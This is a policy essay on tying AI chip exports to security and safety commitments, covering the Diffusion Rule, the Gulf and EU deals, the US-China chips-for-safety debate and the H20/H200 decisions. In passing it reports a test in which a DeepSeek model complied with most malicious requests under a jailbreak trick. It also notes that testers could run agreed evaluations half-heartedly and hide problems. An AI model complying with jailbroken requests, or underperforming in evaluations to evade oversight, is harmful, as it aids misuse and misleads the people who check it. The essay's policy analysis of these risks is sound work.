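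They also wanted a clearer route from the middle group to the favoured one, but advised Washington not to specify which reforms would qualify a country to move up, to preserve US bargaining power. Following that advice would make the incentive less effective, because a government that doesn't know which safeguards will bring it more chips has little reason to adopt any of them, and may suspect that Washington really wants a trade concession.

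The rule never took effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the US Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. The department said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. It promised a replacement.

American technology companies had lobbied against the rule, so its withdrawal is some evidence that a supplier will drop conditions when they cost it sales. But the diplomatic objections were also real, and India and Israel were among the partners that resented being placed in the middle group. Because nobody ever operated under the rule, we can't learn from its withdrawal whether buyers would have met the security standards.

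### The Gulf and European agreements

The Carnegie Endowment described an alternative to general rules, in which Washington would bargain for concessions country by country. It thought this would overload officials, who had needed months to help arrange a single deal between Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 under President Biden. It also feared that the United States might give away valuable technology for trade concessions of little worth.

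President Trump announced an AI partnership with the United Arab Emirates on 15 May 2025, the same week that his administration dropped the Diffusion Rule. The plans included a five-gigawatt data centre campus in Abu Dhabi. According to the White House's summary, the Emirates agreed to bring their national security regulations closer to American ones, with strong protections against the diversion of American technology. They also agreed to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the Emirates. The promise about diversion is a matched incentive, but the investment is a side payment to the United States, which gives the American government a reason to keep supplying chips even if the security turns out to be poor.

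In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided that they met security and reporting requirements. In its announcement, the department described these requirements as rigorous but did not list them. The US government therefore still imposed conditions after the Diffusion Rule ended, but outsiders could no longer read them in a published regulation or check that they were the same for everyone.

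The European Union made its commitment as part of a wider trade settlement. In a joint statement of 21 August 2025, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips for its computing centres. It also planned to adopt and maintain technology security requirements in line with American ones, to stop technology leaking to "destinations of concern". The United States would "endeavor to facilitate" the exports once those requirements were in place. As in a matched incentive, security comes first and easier access follows. But the wording is weak, and the statement included no provision for an inspector or a penalty.

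| Arrangement | Conditions against theft or diversion | Conditions on the safety of models |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Caps, security standards, reporting and limits on location; withdrawn before they applied | None among the main terms |
| US-UAE partnership, May 2025 | Closer national security rules and protections against diversion | None in the White House summary |
| EU-US statement, August 2025 | Security requirements in line with American ones, still to be adopted | None attached to the chips |
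| G42 and Humain approvals, November 2025 | Security and reporting requirements | None announced |

Washington therefore obtained promises about where chips would go and how their owners would guard them, but not promises to test models trained on those chips for dangerous abilities. There is little sign that it asked for any. The United States wants security conditions because they protect its lead over China. A safety condition would have raised the awkward question of whether American developers met the same standard, at a time when no binding federal law required them to test their models. The EU's rules for the most capable general-purpose models came from its own AI Act, not from the chip purchase.

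These agreements are good evidence that a supplier can attach security conditions to chips, but they provide almost no evidence that it could get safety commitments in the same way. A promise to meet conditions also doesn't show compliance, which inspectors have to check after the chips arrive.

### When access is itself the danger

Access can spread the capability that an agreement is meant to contain. Winter-Levy reports the worry that a host government could steal a model from a data centre on its soil, or seize the building if it believed a major breakthrough was near. Saudi agents infiltrated Twitter in 2014 and 2015 and took sensitive information, and a similar operation would be easier in Saudi Arabia. A security condition gives the host a reason to comply in ordinary times, but it can't stop a government that has decided the model or data centre is worth more than all future deliveries.

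Nuclear history offers mixed evidence on whether conditional access works. Stafford and Trager cite studies in which states that received help with civilian nuclear technology were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons and eventually to get them. States that already wanted a bomb may have been keener to ask for help, so the help may not have been the cause. One of these studies also found that joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty made a state less likely to start a weapons programme. After India's nuclear test in 1974, most major suppliers began to require recipients of nuclear help to join non-proliferation agreements. Research by Gibbons, which Stafford and Trager also cite, found that the prospect of this help persuaded some states to join the treaty.

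A supplier of AI technology can reduce the danger by limiting how much it provides. The Diffusion Rule would have kept the largest data centres in the United States and close allies, making it hard for a middle-group country to train a leading model. Such limits do less to prevent misuse of existing models. Aarne and Petrie note that a few compromised chips would be enough to alter or run a model in violation of the rules, though large-scale violations would need more.

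More access may also bring more countries into the race that Winter-Levy describes. Stafford and Trager's bargain avoids this by holding the gap constant and requiring the recipient to stay out of the race. The published terms of the Gulf and European arrangements don't do that, and both regions want AI industries of their own. The case for conditional access is strongest where the buyer wants to use AI widely but isn't trying to build the most capable systems.

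### When buyers can go elsewhere

A buyer will accept a condition only if the technology is still better than what it could get elsewhere. Suppose American chips are worth 10 to a country, and the best alternative, which comes without conditions, is worth 7. The country will accept safeguards that reduce the chips' value to it by up to 3. If the alternative improves to 9, it will accept a reduction of only 1, and a supplier that still insists on 3 loses both the sale and the safeguards.

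In December 2024 Winter-Levy judged that China could not make enough leading-edge chips for its own needs and was unlikely to export many. But answering users' queries may not require the newest chips, so Chinese suppliers could compete in chips for that purpose sooner than in chips for training. Saudi Arabia, facing American restrictions, was already expanding joint ventures with Chinese companies such as Alibaba and had invested $400 million in the Chinese AI developer Zhipu. He also says American controls on commercial satellites may have helped foreign competitors grow.

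A buyer can overstate its threat to turn to China. Changing suppliers means rewriting software and retraining engineers, and a government that makes the threat may mainly want better terms. Companies in the supplying country have an interest in believing it, because a credible foreign competitor is their best argument for looser controls.

Suppliers could agree on common conditions so that a buyer couldn't escape them by switching suppliers. This is the strongest argument for having an international body certify countries rather than leaving each supplier to bargain alone. The United States has some experience with such coordination, because Japan and the Netherlands, which make essential chip-making equipment, have cooperated on its controls against China. But an agreement among American allies would hold only while they controlled the supply. Once Chinese companies could export comparable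 chips in quantity, China would have to agree to the conditions too.

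## Exchanging chip access for safety commitments

China is the hardest country for the United States to supply with chips in exchange for safety commitments, because Washington fears what China would build with them. Sebastian Mallaby, a financial journalist at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute, thinks the United States should consider such a deal anyway. He supported the chip controls in a newspaper essay in January 2023, but began to doubt them after DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a strong model in early 2025, and an eight-day book tour of China in 2026 added to his doubts. He set out his new view in a New York Times article that April, and in more detail in The Wire China's *Sebastian Mallaby on Why the U.S. and China Need to Talk Seriously* (2026).

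He argues that neither government wants criminals or terrorists to use powerful AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and that the United States can't prevent this alone because Chinese companies publish strong models that anyone can download. He thinks the chip controls slow China a little, by his estimate about six months, but have not stopped it from building powerful AI. He therefore calls loosening them "a trade worth considering" if it would help to secure a safety agreement.

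Mallaby would not give up the controls unilaterally, and he thinks talks could begin while they remain in force. He is not sure that China would agree to a deal. His proposed deal would commit both governments to review models before release and to control how companies release them, much as regulators do with medicines. It would also end the release of powerful "open-weight" models, which users can download. He expects other countries to follow because none of them has its own full supply of chips and models.

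### Whether both governments fear the same misuse

American officials accept the first step. According to Semafor, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May 2026 that talks with China would look for ways to keep AI models away from "nonstate actors". Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls in the Biden White House and is now Mallaby's colleague, agrees that an AI-designed biological weapon could be catastrophic for both countries.

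But McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, argues that China's leaders worry much more about falling further behind the United States. He thinks this is partly because they have had no scare like the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on nothing of substance about nuclear weapons until that crisis frightened them both, and they signed two agreements the following year.

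Mallaby had heard this from friends in the Biden administration, so he was surprised when people in China kept raising AI safety unprompted. He had about 30 conversations, which he admits is a small sample. His Chinese translator warned him that an elite was discussing safety while the Communist Party had little interest in anything except accelerating.

Published tests are better evidence than dinner conversations, but the results are mixed. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, writes that Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, said their results resembled his company's. But Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy memo, reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. It also cites a US government test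 in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when a common trick for getting around safeguards was used, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

The two governments may also worry about different victims. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026 but did not release it publicly. The model can find software flaws that experts have missed. Mallaby expects Beijing to restrict any Chinese model with similar abilities to protect China's own networks, but he suspects it might let companies export downloadable versions that would destabilise Western networks.

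His interviewer, Eliot Chen, asked why an agreement would be necessary if China was going to restrict such models anyway. Mallaby answered that the two countries would still need common standards and a promise not to let the danger spill over. This is a good reason for talks, but it also narrows what the United States should seek in exchange for chips. The United States gains nothing by trading chip access for the protection of Chinese networks, which China would protect without a deal. It should instead seek restraint in what Chinese companies release to the rest of the world, since Beijing has less reason to impose that on its own.

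### Whether safety needs China's agreement

The case for involving China rests on the fact that nobody can recall a downloaded model. Mallaby gives the example of a cyberattack in Mexico in which the attackers used Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Anthropic noticed and cut off their access. Nobody could have cut them off if the attackers had been running a downloaded model on their own machines.

McGuire draws a different conclusion from the same danger. Debating Mallaby in the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, he said the best open-weight models come from China, so anyone who fears them should first want to hold back Chinese AI. Mallaby called this the stick and asked about a carrot.

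Holding China back would delay the danger without removing it. If Chinese developers were 24 months behind instead of eight, they would release a given model 16 months later, and companies could use that time to repair their software. In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) think the chip controls have slowed China but only postpone its acquisition of very powerful AI, so Washington will eventually need some agreement with Beijing.

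Such an agreement would be hard to write. Mallaby reports an objection from Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard expert on international treaties, that it is difficult for a treaty to define unacceptable uses of AI because a single model can do both harmless and harmful work, whereas a nuclear weapon looks quite different from a civilian reactor. Mallaby's proposal partly avoids this problem because it would regulate the release of models, which everyone can see. The two governments would still have to agree on tests to determine which models are too dangerous to release.

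The United States would also be asking China for a limit it doesn't impose on its own companies. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that Washington places no restrictions on open-weight models and that the administration's 2025 action plan praised their "geostrategic value". Almost all Chinese models are open, and Beijing would see pressure to restrict them as a disguised attempt to make China less competitive. A limit on open-weight releases would therefore have to bind American companies too.

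### How much the controls hold China back

Mallaby says that China is six months behind the United States, and McGuire says eight. They disagree much more about what will happen next. McGuire expects China to produce only about 2 per cent as much AI computing power as American firms this year, while the amount needed to develop and run a leading model keeps growing. He said on the podcast that the best chip from Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, is about a fifth as good as Nvidia's and, according to Huawei's own plans, will be about a seventeenth as good in two years.

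He therefore thinks the controls are only starting to work, and that closing their loopholes could widen the American lead to 18 or 24 months, though he doesn't show how he reached that figure. The loopholes are large. Chinese companies smuggle chips and also rent computing power abroad. Financial Radars' *For AI Safety, It's Time to Align With China* (2026) lists the rentals among Mallaby's reasons for thinking the controls have failed, while McGuire treats them as a reason to tighten the controls.

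Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) doubts that tighter chip controls would be enough on their own. Smuggling is profitable and hard to stop, developers can improve models with more efficient algorithms, and countries can gain a great deal from using smaller models well. Chatham House would add limits on large training runs, on who may use leading models through the cloud, and on what those users may ask the models to do. An adversary would find all of these limits harder to evade than a chip ban, but they would work only if the United States and its partners applied them jointly.

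Anthropic replies that efficient algorithms don't replace computing power, because researchers need chips to discover those algorithms by experiment. Both sides could be right, since more chips help a country to reach a new ability first, and better algorithms later let others reach it with fewer chips. A model can be good enough for terrorists without being the newest. McGuire himself worries that a small open-weight model on an ordinary computer could one day be dangerous. Chip controls are therefore probably better at preserving an American lead than at preventing the misuse that worries Mallaby.

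The third and fourth steps of his argument are also in tension. If the controls barely slow China, Beijing won't give up much to have them lifted. If they slow China a great deal, lifting them is a valuable reward but a large sacrifice for the United States. A trade is still possible between these extremes, because Chinese companies also want chips to serve ordinary customers, and those sales may benefit China more than they harm US security. But a buyer can use many of the same chips to train a new model.

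The best time to bargain depends on which forecast is right. If the controls only postpone China's progress, as Brundage and Werner believe, the United States should trade them while they are still worth something. If McGuire is right that they hurt China more each year, it should wait. The speed of AI progress also matters. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* suggests in its title that the case for strict controls weakens if machines far more capable than people are a long way off. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who writes the newsletter ChinAI, takes a similar view in *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. If AI takes ten years or more to change the balance of power, China has time to build its own chip industry, and the controls may encourage it to do so.

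### Whether China still wants American chips

The Trump administration approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to ten Chinese companies, but according to Brookings' *Ball game's over*, none had been sold by mid-May 2026 because Beijing objected. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the two presidents did not discuss chip controls at their summit that month. Trivium China's *Chip export controls absent from China-US summit* (2026) concludes that easing the controls no longer looks like a priority for Beijing, which wants China to rely on its own technology even where it is worse.

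The H200, which Beijing was turning down, was almost six times as powerful as the best chip Washington had allowed before, according to a calculation by the Institute for Progress, an American research group, quoted in Asia Times' *America's chip export controls are working* (2026). Huawei didn't plan to match the H200 until the end of 2027 at the earliest.

Chinese companies want American chips more than Beijing appears to. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company saying that a supply of export-controlled American chips would make a "huge, really huge" difference. These companies could lobby for a deal, as Japanese exporters did for the 1993 farm agreement, but Beijing would have to make the safety commitment, so it has to want the reward. It may be feigning indifference to get a better offer. It might also prefer the machines that make advanced chips, which the United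 States and its allies also restrict. Those machines would help China become self-reliant, but they would be a far larger concession because China could use them to produce chips for years.

### When the payment adds to the danger

In the earlier example of a leading state and a follower, testing was worth +4 to the leading state and providing chip access was worth -2, so the package was worth +2. The -2 might include the commercial and military advantage that the leading state gives up, but it leaves out the chips' effect on the danger that the testing is supposed to reduce.

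With more chips, the follower can train more capable models and run more copies of them. Its developers also get closer to the leading state's, and Anthropic argues that companies in a close race feel more pressure to release models without careful testing. McGuire adds that American AI companies are short of chips themselves, so every chip sold to China is one they can't use. Suppose these effects lower the leading state's payoff by another 3.

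| | Leading state | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Safety testing | +4 | −2 |
| Chip access, with the added danger | −5 | +5 |
| Both together | −1 | +3 |

The follower still gains 3, so it still wants the package, but the leading state now loses 1 and should refuse. A tariff cut that reduced the leading state's payoff by 2 would not do this extra harm.

The leading state also has to consider that the follower might take the chips and then not test. If it expects the follower to keep its promise with probability p, and supplying the chips lowers its own payoff by c, its expected gain is 4p − c. When c is 2, the deal is worthwhile if the follower is more likely than not to comply. When c is 3, the chance of compliance has to be above 75 per cent. When c is 5, the leading state loses even if the follower is certain to comply.

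Negotiators might be able to save the deal by making it smaller. If a limited sale of older chips reduced the leading state's payoff by 3 and raised the follower's by 3, the package would leave each better off by 1. The follower could also offer more in return, such as letting foreign experts observe its tests.

A concession on chips could also reduce some dangers. Brundage and Werner warn that if Beijing came to see American AI as a threat to the Communist Party's survival, it might cut corners on safety or even go to war. The concession could ease that fear, in which case the United States would lose less than 5 by making it. Nobody has reliable figures for any of these effects, so we can't use the example to judge whether a real deal would be worthwhile. But it does show that the American government can't work out the loss from giving up the chips separately from the value of the safety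 promise.

### Safety work done for a price

Matt Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI, also objects to the exchange. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) argues that AI safety is a complicated problem that keeps changing, so progress takes a real and lasting desire to solve it. He thinks a country that did the work as a "half-hearted concession" to another would fail. If Chinese officials want only chips from the talks, he thinks the Americans should walk away.

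The objection is strongest for testing. Testers look for abilities that nobody knew a model had, and they can't list every necessary step in advance. If their government wants only the chips, they can run the agreed tests, avoid looking into anything that might reveal a problem, and report that they found nothing. An inspector could confirm that the tests took place but would struggle to tell how hard the testers had tried.

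Sheehan's point is weaker for promises that don't depend on effort. Anyone can see whether a company has published a model, whatever the company's motives. The Montreal Protocol's payments to poorer countries didn't undermine its results, and officials could measure whether a factory had stopped making CFCs. A negotiator who accepted Sheehan's point could still reward restrictions on open-weight releases and leave the search for new dangers to people who want to find them.

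Trading chip access for safety commitments could also discourage work that China would otherwise have done for its own reasons. Once China learns that the United States will offer chip access in return for safety tests, it has a reason to hold some tests back until it gets an offer. This risk grows as Chinese interest in safety grows. Tsinghua CISS, a research centre at a Beijing university, published an article in September 2026 saying that the two countries were beginning to agree on the importance of AI safety. If that is right, the United States would increasingly be trading chip access for work that China already wanted to do.

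### Technical exchange without bargaining

Sheehan calls his alternative "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its own AI safer for its own reasons, whatever the other did, and the two would share some of what they learned. American researchers have more experience testing for extreme risks, while Chinese officials have more experience registering models and writing detailed rules. Talks would also help each side judge whether the other understood a danger and had worked on it seriously. Without that knowledge, each might assume the other was racing ahead without precautions.

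Singer similarly says that the United States should reject a chips-for-safety deal in 2026, as it did in 2024, and he considers a grand bargain to end the AI competition neither realistic nor desirable. His article doesn't examine the exchange in detail. He mainly argues that both countries now take extreme risks seriously enough to discuss them without a concession in return, starting with how to test models and how to organise "red teams", which try to make a model misbehave so that developers can fix the fault.

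MacCarthy and Schonander would limit the talks more strictly, to regular meetings between technical experts in which neither side gives anything up in return for the other's actions. Chip controls and Chinese access to the best American models would stay off the agenda. They cite as a precedent the 2024 joint statement in which Presidents Biden and Xi said that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. They think each government had already decided that this was wise, so the two sides only had to negotiate when and where to announce it.

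There is reason to expect such talks to last. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, find that American and Chinese officials have kept up discussions of shared risks when the meetings were regular, the subject was narrow and both sides found the discussions useful. But keeping talks separate from other issues offers only limited protection. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* notes that China suspended its military and climate talks with the United States after the speaker of the House visited Taiwan in 2022.

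Sharing safety methods also carries a risk, because a test for a dangerous ability can show someone how to build that ability. Sheehan would share a technique that made a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable. Singer would have each side withhold any specialised biological knowledge and its methods for getting models to reveal sensitive data. These risks are probably much smaller than those of a large chip sale.

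Whether an exchange of methods can replace an offer of chips depends on why the follower doesn't test. In the example, it loses 2 by testing. Suppose this is mostly because its experts lack good methods and don't know how much a careless release could harm their own country. If an exchange of methods turned that loss into a gain of 1, the follower would test without receiving any chips. But if it loses 2 because its companies lose sales while their models wait for approval, better methods won't change its mind. Sheehan accepts that safety in parallel may not be enough. He and the other critics of trading chips for commitments offer a good way to address ignorance and mistrust, but not a way to persuade a government that understands the danger and still prefers to race.

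### Chips stay after a promise lapses

Chip sales are harder to reverse than safety commitments. China could stop testing the day after the last chips arrived, and the United States couldn't repossess the chips, which would go on working for years. If the United States then stopped further sales, McGuire estimates that China wouldn't feel the full effect for a few years.

China faces a similar risk. If a Chinese company holds back a new model for six months and the United States then breaks its side of the deal, the company can't recover that time. China has reason to worry about this, since the United States banned one Nvidia chip in April 2025 and allowed it again that July. The risk is still worse for the United States, because if China broke the deal, it would keep the chips and be a stronger rival.

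Delivering the chips in instalments would limit the leading state's loss if the follower broke its promise, but it wouldn't help if the leading state lost more by giving up the chips than it gained from the testing. Suppose the leading state splits its delivery into four yearly batches, and each year of testing is worth 1 to it. If the whole delivery is a loss of 2, each batch is a loss of 0.5. If the follower stopped testing after the first batch, the leading state would lose 0.5 instead of 2. But if the whole delivery is a loss of 5, each batch is a loss of 1.25, and the leading state ends up 0.25 worse off each year even when the follower keeps its word.

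Rented computing power looks better because an American provider could switch it off, as McGuire argued on the podcast. Mallaby asked whether anyone could do that without knowing which customers were Chinese, and McGuire admitted that it was complicated. The Biden administration introduced some restrictions on this kind of use, but the Trump administration removed them without replacing them.

China also gets much of this benefit already. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that the Chinese companies Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on export-controlled American chips in South-East Asian data centres. They can because the law covers the sale of chips but not remote access to them. Washington would have to take this access away before it could offer it as a reward, and Beijing would then see the offer as the end of a punishment. Switching off the chips also wouldn't erase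 a model that a company had already trained and copied to its own computers.

With reliable checks, the United States would learn sooner that China had stopped complying, but it would not get the chips back. Brundage and Werner think verification would probably involve tracking the use of computing power. McGuire says nobody could verify a safety agreement with China. He may be right about testing, for the same reason that Sheehan's objection is persuasive, but he is less convincing about large training runs, which need many chips in one place.

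Selling chips to China might make verification easier. Ding notes that tighter controls would work against cooperation, especially if devices built into chips become a useful way to monitor how the chips are used. By refusing to sell China chips, the United States gives up the chance to put these devices in them. But China could still train a forbidden model on Huawei's chips, so the devices would help most if both countries also built them into their own chips. That would require much more than a chip sale.

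### Safety talks with tighter controls

McGuire sees three ways to make China more willing to accept limits on its AI. The United States could loosen the controls and trust China to keep its word. It could wait for an AI disaster to frighten both countries. Or it could tighten the controls as far as possible while holding talks only about safety. He prefers the third. If China were far behind and afraid of American AI, he argues, it would accept limits on itself in exchange for limits on what the United States could build. It would also be more likely to comply, for fear that superior American AI would catch it cheating.

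Anthropic made a similar case in a May 2026 memo. The company wants Washington to stop chip smuggling, restrict the use of foreign data centres and prevent Chinese developers from copying the abilities of American models by collecting the models' answers. It thinks these measures could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months, and that talks on AI safety are most likely to succeed when that lead is large. Anthropic sells models that compete with Chinese ones, so tighter controls would also help its business.

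Chip controls are linked to safety commitments only if the United States would change the controls in return for China's agreement. If the controls would stay the same either way, the two issues are separate, even if the controls have put China in a weaker position. McGuire's plan keeps them separate, because he wants the controls kept out of the talks and would reward Chinese restraint with American restraint. Anthropic comes closer to linkage, writing that a commanding lead would give the United States "significant leverage" to encourage Chinese cooperation on AI governance, strategic competition and trade.

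Keeping the issues separate, as McGuire does, gives China no direct reason to comply, because the controls remain whatever it does. The only reward left is a limit on American AI, which the United States would have little need to accept if it were two years ahead. In Stafford and Trager's model, a leader that is far enough ahead stops cooperating because it no longer fears being overtaken. McGuire could answer that Americans would still fear a Chinese accident, or a Chinese model in the hands of terrorists. That fear might persuade a cautious president to accept a limit, but Beijing would have to trust future presidents to feel the same way.

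Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at the consultancy DGA Group, thinks pressure would damage the talks. According to Domino Theory, he wrote that Anthropic's memo does not explain how deeper cooperation on safety could survive a harsher effort to hold China back. In his view, publicly describing Chinese progress as the product of theft and authoritarian ambition would make technical talks "harder, not easier". Mallaby makes a related point when he calls the controls an act of aggression, although he would keep them for now.

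McGuire replies that rivals can share a safety measure that helps them both. During the Cold War, the United States quietly cooperated with Moscow on locks that prevent anyone from using a stolen nuclear weapon. But each side could benefit from a better lock without revealing how strong its arsenal was, whereas testing methods can reveal a good deal about what a developer's models can do.

The events of 2026 don't settle the argument. In May, Beijing agreed to talks on AI while the chip controls were still in force, so the controls alone did not prevent talks. But Washington had recently loosened those controls, and nobody has tried the maximum pressure McGuire recommends.

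Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* reports that a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster reacted angrily to Anthropic in late August, accusing the company of bad behaviour. The account, which often signals official thinking, also demanded that the United States prove its AI companies were subject to the same rules on safety, disclosure and audits as a condition for "substantive" talks. This supports Triolo's prediction that pressure would make the talks harder. But the condition was about safety rules, not chips, which is some evidence against McGuire's view that Beijing treats such talks mainly as a way to obtain American technology.

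## How trade disputes reach chip controls, AI rules and AI partnerships

The United States can offer China chips in return for safety commitments only if it hasn't already traded them for something else. Since 2025 the Trump administration has bargained over its chip controls while seeking minerals, revenue and calmer trade relations. It has also used tariffs and a technology partnership to press allies over taxes, online rules and food standards. Few of these disputes concerned AI safety, but they affect what governments can still offer in return for safety commitments and how far they trust one another's promises.

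### How hold-up works

Hold-up can do damage before anyone makes a demand, because the expectation of one can deter investment. Suppose a country is considering building a data centre that will run on foreign chips. Construction costs 6. The finished building will be worth 10 with the chips and 2 without them, so the country gains 4 if the supply is reliable. But once it has spent the 6, losing the chips would cost it 8, so it would give in to any demand that cost it less than that. If it expects a demand that would cost it more than 4, it does better not to build, and the supplier then sells no chips and gets no concession.

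*States Held Hostage* (Carnegie 2014) argues that fear of hold-up prevents a good deal of trade. If so, enforceable trade rules should help most where that fear is greatest. Carnegie found that World Trade Organization (WTO) membership increased trade most between states that differ in power, type of government and alliances. It also increased investment in fixed capital and trade in goods that depend heavily on contracts, where fear of hold-up should do the most harm. Countries choose when to join the WTO, often while making other reforms, so some of the increase may have had other causes.

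Hawaii, then an independent kingdom, had good reason for this fear. An 1875 treaty let its sugar into the United States duty-free, and planters expanded until the economy depended on American buyers. When the treaty came up for renewal, the United States obtained exclusive rights to a naval station at Pearl Harbor.

Carnegie's findings are compatible with package deals, since the WTO itself grew out of one, but they count against letting a stronger party reopen a deal's terms once others have come to depend on them. The WTO gives buyers of AI chips little protection. Just Security's *Export Controls and U.S. Trade Policy* explains that governments have usually treated export controls as a narrow security tool outside ordinary trade rules.

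When a government trades a security measure for something unrelated, other governments also learn that the measure is negotiable. As long as a government refuses to discuss the measure, nobody knows what would persuade it to give way. After the first trade, others can ask again, or create a new problem and demand a concession for removing it.

A state that had slowed its AI developers and let foreign inspectors into its data centres under a safety agreement would have a lot to lose if its partner threatened to leave over tariffs. A partner that had once won a tariff cut this way would have a strong reason to make the threat again.

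### The H20 and the rare-earth talks

Nvidia introduced the H20 in late 2023 as an AI chip it could still legally sell to China. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* describes it as ill-suited to training large models but ideal for running them. On 9 April 2025 the Trump administration sent Nvidia a letter restricting sales of the chip. The United States raised its tariffs on Chinese goods to 125 per cent the same day. China had just placed export controls on seven rare earths.

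Rare earths are metals used in magnets for cars, weapons and electronics. According to *U.S.-China chip war* (Gordon, 2025), China supplies about 90 per cent of them. When China stopped exports in spring 2025, some American and European factories could not get the rare earths they needed.

In May the US and China agreed in Geneva to lower their tariffs, and China agreed to ease its rare-earth controls. As the talks were ending, the US Commerce Department warned companies that using Huawei's AI chips "anywhere in the world" violated American export controls. Beijing was furious and said Washington had undermined the truce. Just Security couldn't establish whether the American trade negotiators had known about the warning.

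Days before the next round, in London in June, the United States added controls on chip-design software and on ethane, a gas used to make petrochemicals. Ethane is easy to buy elsewhere and has little military use, so Just Security concludes that the United States imposed the controls to give its negotiators something to trade. In London, China promised more regular mineral exports, and the United States agreed to lift the new controls.

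Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump on 10 July. Four days later, Nvidia announced that the government had assured it of licences to sell the H20 again. In August Trump confirmed that Nvidia and its competitor AMD would pay the government 15 per cent of their revenue from these sales. The US constitution bans taxes on exports, and a 2018 law prohibits the government from charging to process export licences, so the arrangement was legally doubtful. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent nevertheless suggested extending it to other industries.

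The truce broke down in the autumn. On 29 September the United States extended its controls to many companies owned by firms already on its restricted list. On 9 October China announced rare-earth controls that also applied to companies outside China, and Trump threatened tariffs of 100 per cent. When he and President Xi met in South Korea on 30 October, they agreed to suspend both sets of new controls for a year.

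### The H200 decision

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that American companies could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25 per cent of the revenue. In January the Commerce Department began reviewing applications case by case instead of refusing them by default, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026).

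Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions for these shipments. A seller could ship to China no more than half as many chips as it shipped to American customers for use in the United States, and it could not reduce the production capacity available to those customers. An independent US laboratory had to test the chips, and buyers had to follow screening procedures. Washington would collect its share as a 25 per cent tariff when the chips entered the United States on their way to China. None of the listed conditions concerned the safety of the models that Chinese companies would train.

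The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), an American research institute that favours tighter controls, called the decision a concession to Beijing. FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025) also warns that the decision set a harmful precedent for later negotiations.

### What officials said they had traded

| Decision | What officials said | What analysts inferred |
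|---|---|---|
| United States lifts the software and ethane controls, June 2025 | China made its promise on minerals at the same talks | Washington had imposed the controls to gain leverage |
| United States promises H20 licences, July 2025 | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested that this was in return for magnets. Bessent had denied any such exchange. China said Washington acted on its own | Part of the trade truce, a success for Nvidia's lobbying, or both |
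| Nvidia and AMD agree to pay 15 per cent, August 2025 | The companies would pay in return for licences | An opportunity to raise revenue, added after the trade decision |
| United States allows H200 sales, December 2025 | Trump said he had discussed it with Xi, but named no Chinese concession | A concession to Beijing |

The June exchange is the clearest example of linkage, because each government made a commitment at the same talks. It is much less certain that the H20 chips were part of a bargain. Bessent had told the Senate that there would be no "quid pro quo on chips for rare earths", but Lutnick contradicted him within weeks. Chinese officials denied having asked for the chips.

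Administration officials also said in July that the H20 ban had been a bargaining chip from the beginning, which Rhodium Group notes they had not said before. Either they had presented a negotiating tactic as a security measure, or they had given up a security measure and then changed their account of it. In both cases, other governments have a reason to doubt future American claims that a control is essential to security.

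China's hold on rare earths probably made Washington more willing to relax its controls in general. But the evidence doesn't show that Beijing demanded the H20 in particular, and Huang's meeting with Trump explains the timing at least as well. Rhodium Group suspects that China got a different concession it wanted, perhaps American restraint on chip-design software, in return for approving the American software company Synopsys's purchase of another American firm, Ansys. China's competition regulator approved the purchase the day before Nvidia's announcement.

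### How many chips China bought

If access to the H20 was a concession to China, China made surprisingly little use of it. Officials discouraged companies from using the chip, especially for government work, and a social media account linked to the state broadcaster said it was not green, advanced or safe. Regulators also summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip posed security risks, after the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios suggested that chips could carry location trackers to prevent smuggling. Nvidia replied that its chips had no "kill switches" and should not have any. The episode supports the concern that importers would distrust devices built into chips to verify AI agreements.

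The H200 did little better in China. Nvidia planned to ship 40,000 to 80,000 of the chips by mid-February 2026, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). In January, China reportedly agreed to import several hundred thousand. But the Chinese companies that Washington had approved held off on buying after guidance from Beijing, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* (2026).

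Some chips did arrive later in the year. Reuters reported in November that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, and that intermediaries had brought in small quantities by indirect routes. It also reported that about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large imports (published by CNA as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*). The known purchases therefore total tens of thousands of chips, though nobody has published a full count.

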